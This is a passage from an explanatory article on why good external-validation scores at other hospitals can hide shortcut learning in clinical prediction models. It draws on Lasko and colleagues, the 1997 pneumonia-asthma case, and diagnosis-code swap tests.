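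A good score at another hospital is no more decisive, because the hospitals may share the habits that a shortcut depends on. Suppose all hospitals record routine check-ups mainly for people who feel well. A model that treats the check-up code as a sign of health would score well at each of them, but fail once an insurer made check-ups compulsory for the chronically ill. Lasko and colleagues point out that performance can also improve at a new site simply because more of its patients are easy to classify.

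Lasko and colleagues also discuss a 1997 model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. Patients with asthma were more likely to survive than others because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care. The association would hold at any hospital with the same policy, so external validation there would confirm it. But relying on it to send a patient with asthma home would be dangerous. Lasko and colleagues blame the way the model is used, since it correctly predicted outcomes under usual care but not outcomes without that care.

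Training on several hospitals can remove patterns that hold at only one, but it leaves those they all share. Lasko and colleagues note that adding a new site's data often restores performance there, but performance at a third site can be close to random.

External validation is more informative when researchers combine it with the edits. If the score drops at a new hospital, they can first check how many codes failed to map and whether the outcome is defined the same way, then train a local model to see what score is possible there. Repeating the two swaps at the new hospital would show whether Model A still treats I50.0 and I50.9 alike. If Model B reaches an AUROC of 0.85 there too but still responds to ear wax as it does to heart failure, its shortcut also works at the new hospital.
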